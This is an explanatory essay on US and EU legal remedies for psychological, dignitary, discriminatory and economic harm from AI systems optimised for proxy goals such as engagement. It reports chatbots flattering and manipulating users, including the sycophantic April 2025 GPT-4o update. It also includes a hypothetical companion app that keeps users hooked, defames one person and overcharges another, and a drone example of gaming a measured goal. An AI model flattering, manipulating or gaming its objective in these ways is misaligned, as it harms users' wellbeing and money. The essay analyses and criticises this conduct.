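# Legal remedies for psychological, dignitary, discriminatory and economic harm from AI systems that pursue proxy goals

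## What is a proxy goal, and what harm can it do without injuring anyone physically?

A proxy goal is a measurable quantity that a developer trains or tunes an AI system to raise in place of the outcome people want. For example, a video feed may maximise watch time, and a chatbot may be trained on its users' ratings. Developers rely on such quantities because they can log minutes and clicks but can't directly log whether a user's life goes better. When raising the proxy doesn't produce the outcome people want, they can end up distressed, lied about, discriminated against or short of money, without any injury to their bodies or damage to their property. In the United States and the European Union, they can turn to product liability, the general law of civil wrongs, anti-discrimination law and consumer law. Lawyers disagree about how much of this harm each one covers, and about whether having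 to pay compensation changes what developers choose to maximise.

A developer wants an outcome V, measures a quantity M, and selects the behaviour y for which M(y) is largest. This works as long as the behaviour with the highest M also has a high V. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the system can send one of three replies. Reply A takes her side and asks for more details; it yields 20 minutes of use and leaves her worse off, angrier and up past midnight. Reply B suggests what she might say to her sister tomorrow; it yields 12 minutes and helps. Reply C misreads her message, and she closes the app after one minute. A system that ranks replies by minutes of use picks A. The measure does rank B above C, and a developer who checked it on ordinary replies might well find that minutes and benefit rise together. But it fails for the highest-ranked reply,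 which is the one a maximising system sends.

Real training seldom picks the top-scoring reply every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its replies. In its idealised form, training multiplies the model's initial probability of giving each reply by e^(βM), where M is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to one. If A and B start out equally likely and minutes are the score, a β of 0.1 raises A's share to 69 percent, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 98 percent. The paper proves that an unwanted trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^(βM) among the replies the model already gives. If a model never produces anything like A, this kind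 of training cannot make such replies more common.

### How the measure gets into a feed or a chatbot

A social media feed has far more candidate posts than a user will read, so a model predicts how likely the user is to click, comment on, share or keep watching each one. The operator multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. This is an example of engagement optimisation, which means choosing content or replies by their predicted effect on use, such as time spent, clicks or return visits. If posts that make people angry draw more comments, a heavy weight on comments puts those posts first, even if nobody at the company wants users to be angry. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, blames feeds built to boost engagement for worsening addictive behaviour and mental illness in teenagers, a causal claim that only experiments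 can settle. Engagement is one of many such measures. Lu's examples also include a hospital tool, built to predict patients' costs, that passed over Black patients in poor health.

Chatbots acquire their proxy goals in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from sample answers, it writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the resulting behaviour depends on how they are weighted. The proxy is therefore a mixture that includes user approval. The makers of some companion apps explicitly optimise them for engagement metrics. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example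 of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users.

A company can also use a measure after training, to decide which version to release. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the candidate version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. If it then releases the version with the better numbers, its managers have selected for the highest M, as training does automatically.

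### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both routes operated in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

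OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up but is still a proxy.

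OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the version because of the positive user signals and later described the decision as "the wrong call". According to four employees, users in the test were also more likely to come back to this version daily, and the rate of return had by then become an important measure inside the company. The company's posts omit this detail, which comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

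OpenAI reversed the update within days after users complained loudly, though no court or regulator forced it to. But the version it restored, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded had been too sycophantic. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model with a milder form of the same fault. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year.

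The same reporters found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We cannot establish what the chatbot caused from a list of cases, but we can see who is likely to sue. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by late November 2025, while people who survived a crisis must rely on the law of non-physical harm.

Withdrawing the model hurt people too. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that more than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest, although OpenAI said 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

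### What researchers have learned about sycophancy since

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both whether users approved of AI replies and whether the replies benefited them. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". When a Reddit community had voted that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattering model left them about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends, yet they trusted its replies more and were more inclined to use it again. A shift in stated intentions after one conversation is still far from an injury that a court would compensate.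 *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed users for weeks and found a similar pattern. The conversations felt good in the moment but did not increase users' intellectual humility or their connection to the people around them.

The origin of sycophancy is less settled than the GPT-4o story suggests. The usual explanation is training on human approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues,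 2026) separates two behaviours that such scores can mix. Every model deferred to claims in the question straight after its first training on raw text. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every later version.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied human judgements in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that people favour the more agreeable of two replies, but only weakly. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 chatbot models.

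This fits the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which optimisation amplifies tendencies that a model already has. It does not rule out approval training as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery. Yang and colleagues tested small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and used published training recipes for the preference stage, whereas OpenAI had added feedback from the users of a live product. But if a claimant alleges that an approval metric produced a chatbot's flattery, the developer can now contest that with evidence. The developer may gain little by winning that point, since Yang and colleagues trace the fault to the choice of training data, which the developer also makes.

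### Four users of one companion app

Non-physical harm means psychological, dignitary, discriminatory or economic harm without bodily injury or damage to property. A hypothetical company could cause all four through an app in which each user talks to an artificial friend. The app also shows offers from lenders and sells extras, and its developers have tuned every part of it to lengthen sessions.

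Nora talks to her AI companion for five hours a night. Its messages grow warmer whenever she is about to leave. The harm to her is psychological. After eight months, she has stopped seeing her friends, cannot go an evening without the app, and has been diagnosed with depression.

Paul opens the app once a week, but several of his colleagues use it constantly. Gossip keeps them talking to the app, and it generates a false story that Paul lost his last job for stealing. Paul has suffered dignitary harm, an injury to a person's reputation, privacy or standing as someone owed respect.

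Amina sees loan offers in the app. Its model has learned that people in districts like hers, where most residents share her ethnic background, stay longer when an offer involves many small instalments. It therefore shows her credit at 29 percent a year, while users elsewhere with the same income see 14 percent. Nobody gave the model data on ethnicity, but her harm is discriminatory because she gets worse terms in a pattern that follows membership of a protected group.

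Victor's AI companion repeatedly messages him that it is lonely without him, and he spends 4,000 dollars in three months on virtual gifts, each of which unlocks another hour with it. Lawyers class his harm as pure economic loss because it does not follow from any injury to his body or property.

Saying that the app harmed any of them means comparing their lives with some alternative. Knox and colleagues propose either a world without the AI companion or a world with a more responsibly designed one. The choice matters for Nora, who was lonely before she installed the app. She might be no worse off than she would have been without it, but much worse off than she would have been with a version that didn't keep her from going to bed.

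Nora also could not point to one message that did the damage. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that harms of this type build up over weeks or months of exchanges, none of which a reviewer would flag. They also distinguish a system's effect on behaviour from its effect on the person. Session length records only behaviour, so the company's dashboard would show Nora as a success. Amina, by contrast, cannot see other people's offers and may never learn that hers were worse, a difficulty Lu treats as typical of algorithmic harm.

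Nobody has a reliable count of such harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and sorted them into 12 categories. Grief over discontinued AI companions was among the growing complaints. In a manual check, only 70 percent of the selected posts were actually about harm from AI, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public. The collection is therefore much less useful for estimating how many people suffer these harms than for learning what kinds people report.

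### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay. The most common tort is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, Nora would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable developer would have done, that this failure caused her depression, and that depression is a kind of damage the law compensates. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

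A statutory claim is based on a law passed by a legislature. Statutes can relax the requirements of tort law, for instance by prohibiting a deceptive practice whether or not the deceiver was careless. They also specify who may sue. A private plaintiff is a person or company suing over its own loss, sometimes on behalf of a class of people in the same position. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public, and under many consumer statutes does not have to prove that any particular resident lost anything. Some statutes can be enforced only by officials, so Victor could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under them himself.

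Damages are money paid to the plaintiff, normally to make up for a loss. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter. Civil penalties go to the government, and statutes often set a fixed amount per violation, which adds up quickly for a product with millions of users. Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to stop tuning the app for session length. Many cases settle, and if the court enters the settlement as its own order, it becomes a consent judgment, which the court can enforce. All of these are ex post remedies, available only after a harm or a breach. Ex ante regulation, such as testing, licensing or design rules, imposes duties before anyone is harmed.

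Many of the best-known American rulings on feeds and chatbots came on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, though not its legal conclusions, and asks whether the law would then give a remedy. If Nora alleges that the developers knew session length was making users ill, the judge takes that as given. If the judge rules for her, the case goes on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The ruling does not establish that the developers knew anything, that the app caused her depression or that the company owes her money, and the company can ask for judgment again once the evidence is in. A ruling against her can end the claim for good, though judges often allow a plaintiff to amend a complaint and try again.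 One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so two judges can reach opposite results on nearly identical complaints.

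## When does US tort law compensate distress or lost money on its own?

Courts generally presume a duty of care when a careless act injures someone's body or property. If Nora's phone had caught fire and burned her hand, the manufacturer might deny that the phone was faulty, but it would hardly deny that it had a duty to take care not to burn people. When a plaintiff has lost only her peace of mind or her money, a judge first asks whether the defendant owed her any duty to prevent that kind of loss. If not, her negligence claim fails, however careless the defendant was. The answer varies by state because each state makes its own tort law.

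The District of Columbia Court of Appeals, in *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011), set out three reasons judges have long resisted claims for distress alone. People can invent or exaggerate distress, neither side can easily prove how bad it is, and liability might have no natural end. The court gave less weight to the first two because doctors can now document mental injury much better than a century ago. The third applies even if every plaintiff is honest. The court quoted a warning from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Consol. Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994) that one negligent act could cause real emotional harm to an almost infinite number of people. Judges have a further reason to resist claims for lost money alone, because buyers and sellers can decide by contract who bears which loss.

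### Distress caused by carelessness

Most states allow claims for negligently inflicted distress but restrict who can bring them. Courts in the District of Columbia at first required a physical impact, though a trivial one was enough, such as gauze left inside a patient after a procedure. In 1990 they switched to a zone-of-danger test, under which the defendant's carelessness must have put the plaintiff at risk of physical injury and made her fear for her own safety. A diner who might have swallowed a worm could sue under this test, but hospital patients who learned that a technician had replaced the pain medication in some syringes with salt water could not.

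Some bystanders can also sue for the distress of seeing a relative hurt. In 1968 California's highest court allowed a mother to sue a driver after she saw him kill her daughter. It later limited such claims to close relatives who are at the scene, know that the victim is being hurt and suffer serious distress. Oregon's highest court adopted a similar rule in *Philibert v. Kluser* (2016), again to avoid potentially unlimited liability. New York also requires the bystander to have been in physical danger. In *Greene v Esplanade Venture Partnership*, where a piece of a building's facade fell and killed a child, New York judges still had to consider which relatives qualify.

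The third route depends on the relationship between the parties. Terry Hedgepeth's doctor wrongly told him that he had HIV. According to his evidence, he became severely depressed, and his work and private life suffered until another clinic corrected the mistake five years later. The false diagnosis had never put him in physical danger, so the trial judge ruled for the clinic. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and sent the case back. It held that a duty to avoid causing serious distress exists if two conditions are met:

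1. The defendant has an obligation to care for the plaintiff's emotional well-being, or its relationship or undertaking to the plaintiff necessarily involves that well-being.
2. Carelessness by the defendant is especially likely to cause serious distress.

The court saw little risk of unlimited liability because only people in such a relationship can sue. Courts elsewhere have recognised similar duties for therapists, funeral homes and telegraph companies that delivered news of a death.

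States also disagree about what the plaintiff must have suffered. The Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law published by the American Law Institute, denied recovery for negligently caused distress without bodily harm or other compensable damage. The Third Restatement dropped that requirement and added recovery based on certain relationships between the parties, but some states still require physical symptoms. In the District of Columbia, distress must be "serious" and "verifiable" but need not produce physical symptoms.

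A user with a diagnosed illness therefore has a much stronger claim than one who is only unhappy. Medical records show when Nora's depression began and how severe it was, and a psychiatrist can testify about its likely causes. A user who feels that the app has made her evenings worse has only her own testimony. In a state that requires physical symptoms, Nora's lawyer would have to rely on effects such as lost sleep or weight rather than on the diagnosis itself. The European Union's new product liability directive is broader on this point because it covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

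Nora was never in physical danger and did not see anyone else hurt, so she can use only the relationship route. She can argue that the company sold her an artificial friend, which necessarily involves her feelings and is especially likely to damage them if badly designed. The company would reply that it offered entertainment and never took on the duties of a doctor or therapist. Her argument would be stronger if the company had advertised the app as a remedy for loneliness. It would be much weaker if her complaint were about a video feed.

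The terms of use could also defeat her claim. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals noted that it generally enforces clauses that waive liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence, fraud or wilful wrongdoing. It added that such clauses may be invalid in transactions that affect the public interest.

### Why "outrageous" is hard to prove against an optimiser

A plaintiff can avoid these restrictions by proving intentional infliction of emotional distress. She must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it, and that severe distress resulted. Knox and colleagues stress that this standard is high, since the conduct must go "beyond the bounds of human decency". They regard intentional infliction as the only viable tort claim for purely emotional harm from an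 AI companion. That is too pessimistic if courts extend *Hedgepeth* to companion apps, but a clinic and an app differ enough that many judges may refuse.

Nora's case is difficult because nobody told the system to hurt her. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a drone trained to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, engineers switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that, from near the edge, leaving the circle was the best way to reach the centre. It met its measured goal by a method its designers neither wanted nor foresaw. Lemley and Casey point out that the owners of such a machine may not have acted wrongfully "in any meaningful way". In Nora's case, engineers asked for longer sessions, and the system found that affectionate messages at bedtime produced them. A jury might find the engineers careless but would struggle to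 find their conduct outrageous.

Her claim is stronger if she can show that people at the company knew about the harm. If an analyst reported in March that the bedtime messages were keeping depressed users awake, and managers kept the messages because sessions had grown by 8 percent, she could argue that those managers knowingly disregarded a serious risk. The company would probably answer that warm messages are ordinary commercial persuasion, and it might win. She would also need the analyst's report, but she is unlikely to see it before discovery, and a judge can dismiss the claim before then. This happened to the intentional-distress claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death.

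### Distress that accompanies another wrong

Courts compensate distress much more readily when the plaintiff has already proved a different injury. Lawyers call these damages "parasitic", and the most familiar example is compensation for the pain and suffering of someone hurt in a road accident. The plaintiff doesn't need to satisfy the zone-of-danger or relationship test because the duty to avoid the first injury is already established. Similarly, if Paul proves that the app's false story about theft was defamatory, he can seek damages for his humiliation as well as for the harm to his reputation.

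The distress must still result from the wrong that the plaintiff proves. If Nora, exhausted after a night on the app, fell and broke her wrist, and the company were liable for the fall, she could recover for the pain and anxiety that followed. Her eight months of depression before the fall did not come from the broken wrist, so she would need another basis to recover for it.

### Lost money and the economic loss rule

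Lawyers use "economic loss rule" for two limits on recovery. One applies to buyers whose purchase disappoints them, and the other to strangers who lose money through someone else's accident.

The buyer's version comes from the California Supreme Court's *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965). Seely bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced violently. The dealer tried for 11 months to fix it and failed, though the truck's next owner drove it 82,000 miles with no unusual difficulty. Seely recovered 20,899.84 dollars in payments and lost profits, but only because the manufacturer had promised in writing that the truck was free from defects. The court refused to base the award on strict liability. It reasoned that a manufacturer can meet a general standard of safety, but how well a truck should perform depends on each buyer's business and on what the seller promised.

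The U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986) adopted the same approach for maritime law. Companies that had chartered supertankers sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income after the ships' turbines failed. The Court unanimously rejected the claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that the parties could insure against such losses and that a buyer who accepts a narrower warranty pays a lower price. If the charterers could sue in tort, their customers might sue next, and then the customers' customers. The Court feared that without a limit, tort law would overwhelm contract law.

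The two decisions treat bargaining power differently, which matters to Victor. *East River* covers commercial parties, and the Court remarked that they seldom have very unequal bargaining power. A consumer who taps "I agree" has none. In *Seely*, however, the California Supreme Court expressly declined to limit warranty law to parties with roughly equal bargaining power. It thought consumers, too, could fairly bear the risk that a product would not meet their economic expectations.

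The California Supreme Court applied the strangers' version of the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A storage site near Los Angeles leaked for four months, about 15,000 people moved out, and local shops lost customers. The court held that the gas company owed the shops no duty to protect their income. The shops proposed limiting recovery to businesses within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away. It also cited the Third Restatement, which recognises no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident.

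California makes an exception when the defendant mishandled a transaction that was meant to benefit the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who lost her inheritance because a notary had prepared a will negligently. Fraud is another exception. In the California Supreme Court's *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), an Argentine lawyer alleged that Uber had hidden its launch plans from him while he was its subsidiaries' registered representative, and that police raided his office as a result. The court held that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the duty not to deceive exists independently of the contract and the deception exposes the plaintiff to a risk that the parties did not reasonably contemplate when they signed. The title of a law firm's note on the ruling, Holland & Knight's *Commercial Parties, Transactional Lawyers and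 Litigators Beware* (2024), suggests that companies received it warily.

Victor's case fits these rules poorly. He paid the advertised price for each virtual gift and received the hour it unlocked, so the company broke no promise to him. He might allege that it concealed how it tuned the companion's pleas of loneliness to make him spend. But overspending is a fairly obvious risk of an app that sells extras, so the second condition in *Rattagan* would be hard to meet. Knox and colleagues note that gamblers who sue casinos for exploiting their addiction rarely succeed. They see more promise in state consumer statutes.

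Victor may have one other way to recover his 4,000 dollars. The California Supreme Court does not treat lost money as purely economic when it results from an emotional injury that the plaintiff can sue over. If a doctor found that the app had made Victor ill, and a court accepted that he could sue over the illness, the lost money might count as a consequence of it. The same reasoning would cover Nora's therapy bills.

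### Should courts relax the limits?

A company can take a small amount from each of many people. If a redesign leads two million users to spend 30 dollars each that they later regret, they lose 60 million dollars in total. None of them would hire a lawyer over 30 dollars, and the economic loss rule may defeat their claims even if they sue as a class. The trial judge in the gas leak litigation would have let the shops sue because companies that escape part of the cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions". This argument is stronger for an app whose developers test each change on users, since they can measure its effect before release.

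The fear of endless claims is also weaker here, because an app has an account for every user and a record of every payment. New Jersey's highest court held in 1985 that a company can owe a duty to an "identifiable class" of people whom it has particular reason to expect will lose money, which would fit paying subscribers well. Other courts have almost unanimously declined to follow it. Still, the California Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether the line-drawing problems it described persist in cyberspace. *When Losses Are Too Big* (Nockleby, 2020) criticises an all-or-nothing approach to environmental disasters and proposes an alternative that would compensate some businesses.

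Insurance is a less certain guide. Judges have often assumed that victims can insure themselves more cheaply than defendants can, which is plausible for a shipping company but not for Victor. But standard business policies do not typically cover mental and emotional harm either, according to Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026). Henson expects demand for specialised cover to grow as more of these suits survive early challenges. Until insurers supply it, the developer alone would bear a large award, which might put a small developer out of business.

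The best reason to keep the limits on distress claims is that wider liability could make AI products worse. Honest replies can upset people, so a developer that had to pay whenever a user was distressed would have a reason to train its chatbot to agree with users, and people already complain about flattery. Some developers might withdraw useful products. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. In *Seely*, the judges objected that making a manufacturer compensate disappointed customers would raise prices for all customers.

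These objections weigh against a general duty to avoid upsetting users or costing them money. They are much weaker against a duty owed only to registered users, for serious illness or measurable losses that the company could have foreseen from its own data. Courts could base such a duty on the relationship test in *Hedgepeth*. The duty would have to include harms that a reasonable company would have looked for, because otherwise developers could avoid liability by recording only session length.

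## Can a feed or a chatbot be a defective product because of what it optimises?

Under strict liability, Nora would not have to prove that the company was careless, but strict liability covers only products. If the app is a service, she has to prove negligence, so software companies have a reason to deny that they sell products.

### Product or service?

According to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), American courts developed strict liability in response to mass production. In the 19th century, a person hurt by a badly made product could generally sue only a seller she had a contract with. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early 20th-century case about a car, let injured people sue a manufacturer for negligence without a contract. By the 1960s, a manufacturer could be liable even if it had not been careless. In a typical case, a Coca-Cola bottle exploded because of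 a hairline fracture in the glass. The manufacturer could test its bottles and add the cost of injuries to the price, while the customer had little chance of proving what had gone wrong in the factory.

Courts left services out of product liability, at first to protect professionals. A doctor or an architect exercises judgement for a particular client, and judges were wary of making them pay for bad results they had taken care to avoid. A chatbot is neither a product nor a service as defined by a California court that Sharkey quotes. The court defined a product as a physical article made by a manufacturing process, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance".

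Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal. They disagree about social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two rulings from 2023. In one, *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". In the other, a federal judge hearing suits over teenagers' addiction declined to classify whole platforms and considered whether each disputed function was a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product because the claims focused on specific design features.

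The federal judge's approach suits a complaint about a proxy goal, though the goal is harder to identify than a button on the screen. A company sets the goal in advance and applies it to every user, much as a carmaker fixes the width of an axle. The company can test the goal's effects beforehand, but users cannot inspect them. The reason for sparing professionals applies poorly here, because nobody at the company is exercising judgement about Nora when the app answers her. The company could reply that the app answers each user differently, as an adviser would, but Nora is complaining about the one set of training choices that produces all those answers.

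Sharkey would go further and treat AI as a product because it can do harm on a massive scale. Scale is a good reason to want strict liability but a weak test of what counts as a product, since a national bank can also harm millions of people without its advice becoming a product.

Persuading a court that the companion app is a product would not be enough for most of the four users. Sharkey notes that product liability typically compensates physical injury or property damage. Nora would still have to persuade the court that depression counts as an injury. Victor would gain nothing in California, where *Seely* excludes purely economic losses from strict liability.

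### How a jury would judge a goal

The exploding bottle had a manufacturing defect because it differed from its intended design. An app that was tuned to lengthen sessions and does so works as designed, so Nora has to allege a design defect, meaning that the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Courts use two main tests for design defects.

Under the consumer-expectation test, which the Second Restatement adopted in 1965, a product is defective if ordinary consumers would consider it unreasonably dangerous. Nora could argue that nobody expects an artificial friend to grow warmer whenever she tries to go to bed. The company would reply that everyone knows apps are hard to put down. Oddly, the test makes a danger harder to sue over as it becomes better known. Most adults now know that a feed can take up a whole evening, but far fewer expect a general assistant to confirm a delusion, so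 the test favours plaintiffs more in the chatbot cases. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), however, California's highest court limited the test to cases in which jurors can rely on everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that the training of a language model is well outside that experience.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury decides whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The Third Restatement (1998) also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits while reducing the risk. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted this strict version, but most apply some form of risk-utility test. California lets a plaintiff use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits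 outweighed the risks. This helps a plaintiff who cannot see how the company trained its model.

Suppose M is the current goal and M′ the proposed alternative. Let H be the expected harm to users under each goal, U the benefit they get from the product, and C the cost of making the change. The current design fails the test if

H(M) − H(M′) > U(M) − U(M′) + C.

Suppose the companion app has a million users, and tuning it for session length makes 2,000 of them ill each year, at a cost of 20,000 dollars each. A different goal that prevented half of these illnesses would avoid 20 million dollars of harm. If users would lose conversations worth 8 million dollars to them, and the engineering would cost 2 million, the change would cost 10 million in total, less than the harm it avoids, so the present design is defective. Juries don't do this calculation, but it shows what the two sides would dispute.

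Suppose the company would also lose 15 million dollars in revenue because people would use the app less. If that loss counts towards C, the cost of changing the goal rises to 25 million dollars and the design passes. The company could cite *Barker*, which lists the financial cost of an improved design among the factors for a jury. But counting all the lost revenue would be a mistake, because part of it is money people paid for conversations they valued, which U already includes. The rest came from the overuse that Nora is suing about, and counting it would make a design easier to defend the more money it made from compulsive users.

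### What the alternative design could be

The developer could change the training signal by still rewarding minutes but subtracting a penalty from flattering replies. In the example of the quarrel between sisters, where a β of 0.1 gave the flattering 20-minute reply a share of 69 percent, a penalty equal to 8 minutes would make it as likely as the helpful 12-minute reply. A penalty equal to 20 minutes would reduce the flattering reply's share to 23 percent and the average conversation from about 17.5 minutes to 13.9. The company would lose about a fifth of its usage, but the user would get the helpful reply about three times out of four.

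To apply such a penalty, the developer needs a second model to recognise flattery, and this model will make mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so a crude penalty would also remove replies that users were right to like.

A plaintiff may not have to devise an alternative design if the defendant has already used one. OpenAI replaced the April 2025 version of GPT-4o with an earlier, less sycophantic one in about a day. That is good evidence that a safer design was available and cheap to deploy. It is weaker evidence that this design would have prevented the harm, since the earlier version also flattered users. And if most of a model's sycophancy is present before preference training, as the findings of Yang and colleagues suggest, removing only the thumbs-up signal might not have helped the plaintiff.

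A one-hour cap on sessions would have cut Nora's evening use from five hours to one, and an engineer could build it in a few days. It would also cut off users in the middle of a crisis and users whom the conversations help. The system would still pursue the same goal, choosing the most gripping replies within the hour, and Nora could open a rival app afterwards. A narrower rule, which stops the app from making new appeals to stay once a user has said goodnight, would probably preserve more of the benefit.

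**Ranking by stated preference.** A feed's operator could ask a sample of users which posts they want more of, train a model to predict the answers, and rank posts by those predictions. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so the predictions would be rougher, and people may name the posts they think they ought to like. Stated preference may still be a better measure than time spent for a feed, but it could be worse for a chatbot, because a thumbs-up is already a stated preference and users in OpenAI's A/B test said they liked the version the company had to withdraw. An expert witness who proposed this alternative would also have to specify when to ask users, since Nora would probably rate a conversation differently at midnight and at breakfast.

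National Law Review raises a deeper objection to all such proposals, which is that no particular line of code produces a given reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that with generative AI "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This is a serious problem for a plaintiff who must show that a different design would have prevented one particular message. It matters less if she argues that the goal itself was defective, because the developers specified which signals to reward and how heavily to weight them, and they can train or test the model with different weightings and compare the results across thousands of conversations.

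A plaintiff can avoid having to identify an alternative design by alleging failure to warn, the claim that a manufacturer should have told users about a risk that was not obvious. Most courts ask whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. The duty to warn can continue after the sale if the company learns of a substantial risk, and an app's operator, unlike the maker of a bottle, receives new data about its customers every day. A warning costs almost nothing to add, so a company has little excuse for omitting it. But a company that loses such a case can add a warning to its sign-up page and continue to optimise for session length.

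The label "product" therefore matters less than lawyers' efforts over it suggest. Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected", and a jury would weigh a system's goal against the alternatives in much the same way under strict liability or negligence. The most important trial so far went ahead without strict liability. But the label still affects who has to prove what, and it decides whether a plaintiff can win without proving fault. *Jacobs* also shows that a judge may dismiss even a negligence claim because no product is involved.

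### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., also known as Kaley, a woman from Chico, California, was 20 at the time of the trial. She testified that she had used social media "all day long" as a child. She started using YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine or eleven (news reports differ). She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, along with TikTok and Snap, which both settled before the trial. Her suit was a bellwether, a test case to help both sides estimate what about 2,000 similar pending suits were worth.

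Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court, who oversees the coordinated California cases, dismissed the plaintiffs' strict liability claims in October 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products for that purpose. She let their negligence claims proceed, but Section 230 limited what they could call negligent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) quotes her ruling that the companies' decisions to allow certain content could not be a basis for liability, though expert witnesses could testify about how the companies had designed their platforms. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 she refused to rule for the companies without a trial and sent three cases to juries.

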